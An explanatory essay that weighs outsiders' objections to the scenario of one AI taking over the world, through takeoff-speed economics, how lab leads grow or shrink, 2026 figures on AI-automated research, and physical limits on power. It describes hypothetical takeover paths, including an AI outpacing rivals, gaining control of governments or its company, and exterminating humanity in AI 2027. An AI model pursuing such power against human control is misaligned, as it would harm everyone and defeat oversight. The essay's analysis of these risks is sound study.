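# Objections to the single-AI takeover scenario, and how to plan for a worst case that may be unlikely

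## The takeover argument and the people who dispute it

Some people who study artificial intelligence think a machine far more capable than any human could take control of the world from humanity. In the version critics attack most often, one AI system takes over alone and fast. It gets far ahead of every other AI, uses its lead to gain power, and meets no effective resistance. Many of the critics work outside AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could go badly wrong and how to prevent it. They argue from economics, the history of technology, or how companies and states behave. The dispute in its present form dates to 2008.

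### What the words mean

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the world's resources and decisions against human will. If a dictator conquered his neighbours with obedient machines, that would not be a takeover in this sense, because a human would still be in charge.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all cognitive work. The size of the gap is an open question, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as large as the gap between people and frogs or fieldmice. The paper distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. An AI of any level is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not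 intend, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. The research group AI Impacts compares two ways of measuring its speed. Bostrom used elapsed time: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Having two definitions causes a good deal of confusion. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff includes a stretch of growth at roughly six times today's pace, and the whole takeoff could be short enough for Bostrom to call it moderate. Someone who says they expect a slow takeoff may well be predicting upheaval within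 a few years.

The usual reason for expecting speed is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues describe several such feedback loops. AI could write better algorithms, design better chips, or help factories produce more chips, and each gain would make AI better at producing the next. They think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process.

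A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that nobody can stop its holder from doing as it wishes. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that how large a lead is needed depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. In a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's work led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*), one participant offered Cortés and Pizarro as historical examples, since they brought down two empires with a few hundred men. Others replied that local rebels and European diseases accounted for much of their success.

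A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top and no effective rival. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), it can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI could produce one, because whoever held the lead could keep everyone else from catching up. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore a position someone holds at a given moment, and a singleton is the world order that may result from using it.

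### The argument in five premises

With these terms the single-AI takeover argument fits into a short list.

1. People will build AI far above human ability.
2. One system gets far ahead before the others catch up.
3. Its cognitive lead gives it the means to overpower everyone.
4. No rival, defender or state stops it in time.
5. Its aims conflict with human control or survival.

If all five premises hold, the AI takes over. The critics mainly dispute premises 2 (*lead*), 3 (*power*) and 4 (*resistance*).

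The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the takeover argument, gives the most compact account of how its middle part is supposed to work. The account is in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI. The team and the AI quickly find several related innovations. The AI is soon better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, stealing, or some mix of the two. Its resources outgrow the world economy, and it takes over, all within days to months. Hanson thinks this looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

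More recent versions of the argument start with a large company or a superpower that is ahead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects published views of this kind. In these accounts, AI systems come to do most or all AI research themselves. Each competitor's progress then depends on how good its best AI is at research, so the leader improves fastest, and even a small initial gap grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and huge swarms of coordinated drones. Eventually it can disarm every opponent while suffering little harm itself.

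Many of the people who tell this second story are not afraid of a takeover. They hold what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, and they expect the winning AI to obey its operators. They accept the premises of lead, power and resistance but reject premise 5. Those who hold what the paper calls the extinction doctrine agree with them about the pace of AI but expect humanity to lose control, either to one system that suddenly turns hostile or by gradually handing over economic and political functions to many systems. A third camp, which holds the replacement doctrine, expects AI to do much of the work that humans now do without giving anyone the means to prevail over everybody else. The premises of lead and power therefore support both the conclusion that the race to superintelligence will end in disaster and the conclusion that one should try to win it. A critic who refutes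 those premises also removes a good part of the case for racing.

Premises 1 and 5 have opponents too. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, cite the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as possibly one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. On the other side, they cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. But the objections to lead, power and resistance don't depend on how these disputes turn out, and Hanson himself wrote flatly that superintelligences will exist. It makes sense to grant both premises for the sake of argument and test the ones between them, which concern how one machine could beat everybody.

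### A short history of the quarrel

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the matter on their shared blog. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very suddenly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then asked why anyone who wouldn't believe this of UberTool should believe it of an AI.

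Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that it was already worth thinking about. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance under 1%, Yudkowsky above 10%. In 2011 they debated again, live, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control far more of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience went from 45 for and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against. The debate mainly made people unsure, and Hanson told them they should be unsure.

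Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public and introduced most of its vocabulary. Christiano, commenting in Grace's reading group, agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Christiano developed this doubt into a position four years later. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that takeoff will be gradual because somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, and that version will already change the world. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as the heir to Hanson, whose own forecast had held up poorly. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be digital copies of human brains, but machine learning advanced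 much further than brain copying. Christiano was more moderate than Hanson and still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Alexander also explains why people outside the debate should care about the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, people can see the danger coming, test AIs that fall just short of human ability, and win government support, though no single actor controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning, so any safety work that is going to help must be done beforehand.

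Three texts published in 2025 represent the current positions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with Alexander and three others, follows a fictional company as its AI takes over AI research. In one of its two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. Alexander has therefore taken a side in the debate he also chronicles. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose both views in "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and base their policy advice on that.

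In September 2026 the dispute spread beyond specialists. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that the figure was "not unreasonable".

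Critics replied quickly, and the magazine *Prospect* gathered several of their replies in a long sceptical essay. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that regulation based on a fantasy of the future neglects the technology we already have. The linguist Emily Bender objects that the news treats people in the industry as the experts and puts their critics in a "sceptics box". The essay argues that the real counter-argument concerns how the industry has framed the issue, and explicitly dismisses numbers and probabilities as irrelevant.

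Some of this is surely fair criticism of the news. But a company can profit from a frightening story that is true, so the complaint about framing does not affect the premises about lead, power and resistance. *Prospect*'s discussion of whether machines are conscious does not affect the argument either, because none of the five premises requires them to be.

### Arguing from outside

An *outsider's rebuttal* is an objection to takeover scenarios that rests on general knowledge of science, business, politics or history rather than on technical work in AI safety. The label describes where the evidence comes from and doesn't judge the critic. Muehlhauser counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the local intelligence explosion, but Hanson's case is still an outsider's rebuttal because it draws on what economists know about growth and innovation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom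 Rendall and colleagues cite, offers one about resistance, arguing that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The psychologist Steven Pinker's objections to takeover scenarios are also outsider's rebuttals. A blunter example is a post on the economics blog Econlib, whose author sided with Hanson against a sudden "foom" but was surprised that he took superintelligence seriously at all. One reason given was that "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination."

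Hanson made the same point more carefully. He argued that it is very easy to invent new concepts for a situation nobody has seen, so we should prefer concepts that many researchers have already tested on real cases. Yudkowsky granted that this was a strong point, but replied that human brains did the thinking in every case economists have studied, and the dispute is about what happens when that is no longer true. Neither man could settle this by pointing to his credentials. An outsider may notice an assumption that everyone in a small field shares, but may also miss the one technical fact that makes the new case different from the old ones. The only way to find out which has happened is to examine the particular objection.

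The dispute involves two questions, so it would not be over even if the objections turned out to be good, though people on both sides tend to treat it that way. The first is whether the rebuttal is sound: whether lead, power or resistance really fails, and how surely. The second is what a person responsible for managing risk should do if the rebuttal is *probably* sound. Hanson's investor faces both. She has to judge whether UberTool has any chance of doing what it plans, and decide how much a very small chance of an enormous result is worth to her. She can't learn the latter from studies of past companies. Hanson did not think that a probability under 1% settled the practical question. He and Yudkowsky agreed before they began debating that some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly.

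## Can one system get far ahead of all others?

For one system to get far ahead of all others, its improvements have to lead to further improvements, and its owner has to keep most of the benefit. Fast progress alone is not enough, because if all the laboratories speed up together, the front-runner may stay only slightly ahead, however much the world changes. Economists have studied the feedback between improvements in some detail. The question of who keeps the benefit gets less attention and probably matters more.

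### When self-improvement speeds up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so progress speeds up only if the machines improve faster than the problems get harder.

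The nine economists who wrote the paper start from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, so that when A doubles, reaching a given ability takes half as much computing power. Let L be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve.

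Now let AI do the research. Better software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, so L rises in step with A, and A can take L's place in the formula:

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If it is below 1, progress slows even though the number of researchers is multiplying. At exactly 1, growth is steady.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, show how much depends on this ratio. They define it as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a ratio of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If this pattern continued indefinitely, software would double infinitely many times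 in less than three months, so some physical limit has to intervene, and nobody knows how far off it is. With a ratio of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress keeps slowing.

But even in the fizzle, the software still gets about thirty times better in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly today's rate of progress from all sources combined, and it would start from systems that already match human researchers. A ratio below 1 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least for the first year.

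Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β before full automation. As long as humans do the research and growth is fairly steady, it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson take their main figures from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision (with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson adjust them upwards for gains in ability and for improvements made after the main training run. Their best guess is between 1 and 4.

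Eth and Davidson point out a serious weakness in their guess. The researchers behind those figures had more computing power for experiments every year, and they might have discovered much less without that increase. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their range to 0.5–2.

Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1. They use an estimate that AI software gets three times as efficient each year, and they assume that research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments, also triples each year. Other published estimates of software progress run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. Using those estimates instead gives ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1. The boundary between self-improvement that runs away and self-improvement that dies out lies well inside that range, so this model can't establish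 which will happen.

Training time also slows AI progress. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total stays under eight months no matter how many runs there are. If each run takes nine tenths as long, the limit is twenty months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But even a delay affects whether one system can get far ahead, because rivals keep working in the meantime.

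### The case for gradual and shared progress

Hanson objects that a firm gets most of what it knows from other firms, so even a very inventive one may fail to outrun them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that many people improve many technologies over decades, and that each improvement gives others something to build on, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway. Hanson's UberTool looks so implausible because it plans to make by itself the kind of improvements that firms in an economy make by building on each other's work.

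Christiano applies his point about slightly worse versions to self-improvement. In the exchange that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* records, he accepts that powerful AI will help to build better AI and that this will lead to runaway growth. But he argues that an AI that is excellent at improving itself will have predecessors that are "mediocre at self-improvement", and that those will already have sped up the whole field. By the time anybody owns the excellent one, its competitors will also be working faster than firms do today.

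In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that AI self-improvement had already begun and looked nothing like Bostrom's picture of an AI redesigning itself within days. In Meta's technical paper on its language model Llama 3.1, he counted more than thirty places where the company had used Llama models to filter or produce training data. The human staff still grew, from around 170 people credited in the Llama 2 paper to 736 in the Llama 3.1 paper. Lee expected AI to write 80, 90 or 95% of the code for new models within a few years, with no clear moment when it takes over the job. Even if there were such a moment, he thought, productivity need not jump, because AI would already be writing most of the code.

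The forecast about code has held up well (the 2026 figures appear below), but the inference about productivity is weaker. A reader commented on the essay that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when AI has taken over the last few tasks that still need people, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes five times as fast when AI does 80% of the work, ten times at 90%, twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. The real figures would be lower, because the machines also need time and computing power. But AI's share can rise gradually while most of the acceleration comes with the last few percentage points.

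Lee and Christiano are probably right that there will be no single day on which everything changes, but gradual progress doesn't rule out one system getting far ahead of the others. Eth and Davidson say explicitly that their software explosion needs no discontinuous jump. Hanson's point about borrowed ideas bears much more directly on whether one system can get far ahead, since it implies that a company can't speed itself up very much without speeding up its rivals.

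### Why it might still be sudden

Yudkowsky grants that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once somebody has found the right thing to measure, but he denies that it must look smooth to the people living through it. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The growth rate stays the same, but the year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

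Yudkowsky also thinks the underlying progress can jump. He cites the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which wasn't just an earlier machine with four times the wingspan, and the first atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor. His favourite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Brains had grown for a very long time without much effect, and then one more increase of about the same proportion led to language, mathematics and eventually nuclear weapons.

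Christiano has a good answer to the chimpanzee analogy. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so it could leave large, easy gains untouched for millions of years. AI companies look for those gains, and if a simple change made a product ten times better, they would probably have made it already. Yudkowsky replied that humans were not selected for building nuclear plants either, yet a brain that evolved for chipping flint turned out to be general enough to build them. He conceded that the curve of progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers deliberately aim for generality. Alexander came away thinking that the analogy deserves little weight, and that seems right.

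Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a more specific route to a sudden lead in "Foom and Doom", a pair of essays from 2025. He doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence and expects that a different kind of algorithm will, one that works more like the human brain. At first it would do nothing that language models don't already do better, so hardly anyone would pay attention. Once it did something impressive, he thinks, getting from there to superintelligence would take very little further research, perhaps thirty person-years or less. Christiano's argument from precursors does not apply in this scenario, because nobody makes money from the mediocre version and the world does not speed up beforehand.

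If Byrnes is right, most estimates of λ/β describe the wrong technology. The usefulness of language models in AI research counts somewhat against his view that they are a dead end, but it doesn't rule out a better method that nobody has found yet. But he expects the new algorithm to take little research and little computing power, so others could copy it quickly once they knew it worked. Its inventor would have to use the lead soon or lose it.

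The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, does not depend on a new paradigm or a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with the group, doubt that AI research can speed up without limit. They point out that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last decade. As a field grows, it can even become harder for new ideas to break through.

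In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that conformity could slow AI research and that automation will increase gradually. But it argues that gradual growth can be extremely steep, using an image from Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Every point on Mount Everest is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Alexander had used the image for a forecast by Tom Davidson, the co-author of the Forethought report. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

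The group's better argument is that AI laboratories can adopt AI before anyone else. Hospitals and courts take years to trust a new system. A laboratory faces hardly any regulation, knows its own models best, and can use them as soon as they work. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy therefore does not slow the feedback loop. It may even widen the gap between laboratories and everyone else, but not the gap between one laboratory and another, since they all have the same advantage. If laboratories also crowd around the same ideas, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they would probably stay fairly close together.

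### What a three-month lead is worth

A short lead can become a large one if automation greatly speeds up research. In one example, Company A automates its research and speeds it up tenfold, while Company B is three months behind and still works at the old pace. By the time B automates its own research three months later, A has done work that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. If automation only doubled the speed, A would have done six months' worth. B then works as fast as A and stays three months behind, but in the tenfold case that gap amounts to thirty months of work at the old pace.

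Now suppose A sells its AI to everyone from the first day. B gets the tenfold speed-up at the same time as A. B still has to make up work that would have taken three months at the old pace, but now takes nine days.

| Who has the faster research | Speed-up | Work separating A and B, at the old pace | Time B needs to reach A's current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, for three months | 2× | 6 months | 3 months |
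| A alone, for three months | 10× | 30 months | 3 months |
| Both from the start | 2× | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Both from the start | 10× | 3 months | 9 days |

The same invention multiplies the lead if only the leader has it and nearly eliminates the lead if everybody gets it. The example holds the speed-up constant, which is unlikely under the growth model. If λ/β is above 1, a three-month lag contains more and more doublings. When software quality doubles every month, the leader's software is eight times better than the follower's. When it doubles every week, the same lag makes the leader's software about 8,000 times better. If λ/β is below 1, the quality gap narrows again, although the follower stays three months behind.

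Years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff, and he put the chance at 30% or more. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then estimated that a lead of about thirty years would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, could probably have beaten the whole world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes lead by that much.

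For one system to get far ahead, its lead has to survive while AI development speeds up. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spies and leakers would still be human and wouldn't become ten times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but technology leaks more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

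He later corrected a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. Similarly, if each project relies on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

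The share of its own progress that a laboratory produces in-house puts a number on Hanson's argument and determines which rows of the table apply. Kokotajlo guessed that if one company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He didn't explain how he arrived at that figure. He and Christiano disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and go on to win a war easily, and doubted this only for smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of it by lobbying and other means, and that the company might by then be under the control of its own AI.

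How much a leak or theft reduces a lead depends on what gets out. If B steals A's finished model after two months, it gains the tenfold speed and all the progress built into that model from A's twenty months' worth of work at the old pace. A stolen or published idea gives B much less, but it can still save a lot of work. The Decoder describes interviews that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, held with two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work. A follower who hears which idea succeeded can skip most of those hours, so imitation takes much less work than invention. This suggests that a leader has to hide its results as well as its methods.

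### The evidence of 2026

The laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the company's figures, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

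OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

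Most of these numbers measure activity or money. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and a researcher who spends $600 a day on agents may get much less than $600 worth of help. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the feedback from the activity. In the simple model, research effort rises in step with software. Their fuller version uses the increase in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. With λ/β at 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each point adds at least 15% to research productivity.

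The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, a bit under 60% of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

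But 9% is an average over all 16 points, and the later points were surely worth more than the early ones. If the same fourfold gain had come within the last nine points, it would have met the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list many possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

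Tests of AI working alone have had more modest results. METR estimated that people in the NanoGPT contest need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each one-per-cent gain in speed. At that rate, $10,000 of human work buys about four per cent. METR then let six AI models work on the problem independently, each starting from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend. They made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots in an orchard that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, a laboratory that starts using a new agent gets a burst of improvements, and then progress returns to roughly its former pace until a better agent arrives.

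Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which a burst like that can end. One kind of algorithm may be close to its ceiling: a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed. Or AI may improve one part of the process while another part, which it can't improve, comes to account for nearly all the cost. They also think it more likely that AI will accelerate at narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at everything that matters in the outside world. A lead in narrow skills could still be large, but it would be a weaker basis for the premise of power. (Cunningham is an author of the economic model, the METR note and the orchard comparison, so these are not three independent opinions.)

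Forecasters disagree widely. In August 2025 a METR study asked for the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines software and hardware, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help. The questions differ, and an AI might build its successor without any great acceleration, so both forecasts could prove accurate. But Clark works for a company that sells the technology, and the superforecasters answered before most of the 2026 figures existed.

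Outsiders may not notice when AI self-improvement begins to run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI research. The number is above 1 when each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. In this model it can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if money and chips drive it. The visible pace of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a runaway has begun.

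So far no single company has the loop to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported heavy use of AI in their research within the same few months, and both sell the kind of model that does this work. Their own staff do get the models first. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. He was writing on 6 September, so if he is right, they had it to themselves for about six weeks at most. Even at the fourfold pace that Anthropic's engineers claimed, six weeks would produce only about six months of research at the old pace. That is a useful commercial advantage, but far less than the thirty years in Kokotajlo's comparison. The lead would grow if a laboratory kept its best system to itself for a year, or if the speed-up became much larger while rivals were still waiting.

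## Does greater intelligence bring power over the physical world?

Suppose a laboratory did keep its best system to itself long enough to get far ahead. The system would still be software that depended on other people's chips and electricity. To take over, it would have to turn better thinking into control over factories, weapons, money or people. Definitions of superintelligence can hide this step. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander has in mind an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". The premise of power concerns how the AI would get these labs and factories, and whether they could work that fast.

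### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "intelligence" is the wrong thing to worry about. They distinguish *capability*, roughly how well a system performs tasks, from *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans can change the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and large organisations. Their distant ancestors could not, although they had much the same biology and brains. Measured by power, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors.

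Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they don't accept that greater capability must bring greater power. An AI can write a flawless plan for a factory and still have no land to build it on. They would therefore focus on limiting what capable systems can access. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can limit access for long, and try to give the systems harmless aims instead.

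The distinction is useful, and takeover scenarios often blur it. But the same history can support the other side. If two groups with equal brains can differ so much in power, a group with much better tools can dominate another without being cleverer. What matters then is how quickly an AI could get such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with its help. That may be true while the AI is helping, but in the takeover argument the most capable system works against its users, who have only weaker systems to turn to. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate study. That is reasonable in an essay mostly about the economy, but military power is the kind that matters most to the takeover question.

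So far, events fit the view of AI as a normal technology fairly well. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right. He finds it all the more puzzling that growth, job losses and radical changes in daily life have not followed. This is good evidence that capability doesn't turn into power by itself, but weaker evidence about a system that actively seeks power, because customers and managers now decide how fast AI spreads.

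### What thinking cannot speed up

Critics of takeover scenarios argue that intelligence alone could not overcome several obstacles, including a lack of data. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but it isn't clear that science has sped up much. Researchers often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries come when the necessary concepts and instruments exist, and that one more genius would not have made them happen much sooner.

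Defenders of the takeover argument often cite AlphaZero, which taught itself the board game Go in about a day and surpassed everything humans knew about it. But Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and the program produced its own data by playing against itself. Self-play can't reveal how a new alloy behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which also improve by repeatedly driving and collecting data. That process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let cars that drove badly learn on public roads. An AI that didn't care whom it hurt could ignore that limit, but it would still have to collect data in the physical world.

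Intelligence can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, spares biologists much slow laboratory work. But it learned from the results of decades of such work, so its success is stronger evidence about fields with plenty of data than about designing a weapon that nobody has built.

Manufacturing is another obstacle. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Advanced weapons need special materials, precision tools, repeated tests and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. The hardware maker geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, writes that he believed in a sudden takeoff until he had to ship a product about as complex as a mobile phone. He describes suppliers sending the wrong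 part and devices failing at random after twenty minutes. A chip takes three months to make, and cheap freight from China takes three weeks by sea, where "Claude chanting by the engine won't make the boat move faster". He considers these problems manageable, but he doesn't think human slowness is usually the cause of delays.

The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, extends the complaint to whole supply chains. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. His main example is the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI called Consensus-1 exterminates humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks *AI 2027* treats the physical world like a computer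 that can be hacked, or a chessboard on which the better player always finds a way to win. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being noticed.

These two objections don't work equally well against *AI 2027*. The haulage objection is about timing. If construction takes until 2045, the 2030 date is wrong, but the danger is only delayed. The detection objection matters only if the AI has to hide what it is building. In *AI 2027*, the construction comes before the killing, and Consensus-1 attacks when its factories have spread so far that people are in the way. If governments and companies had welcomed the factories, the AI would have had little to hide until the end. Kaveh is also arguing against extinction, and an AI could take control without killing anybody.

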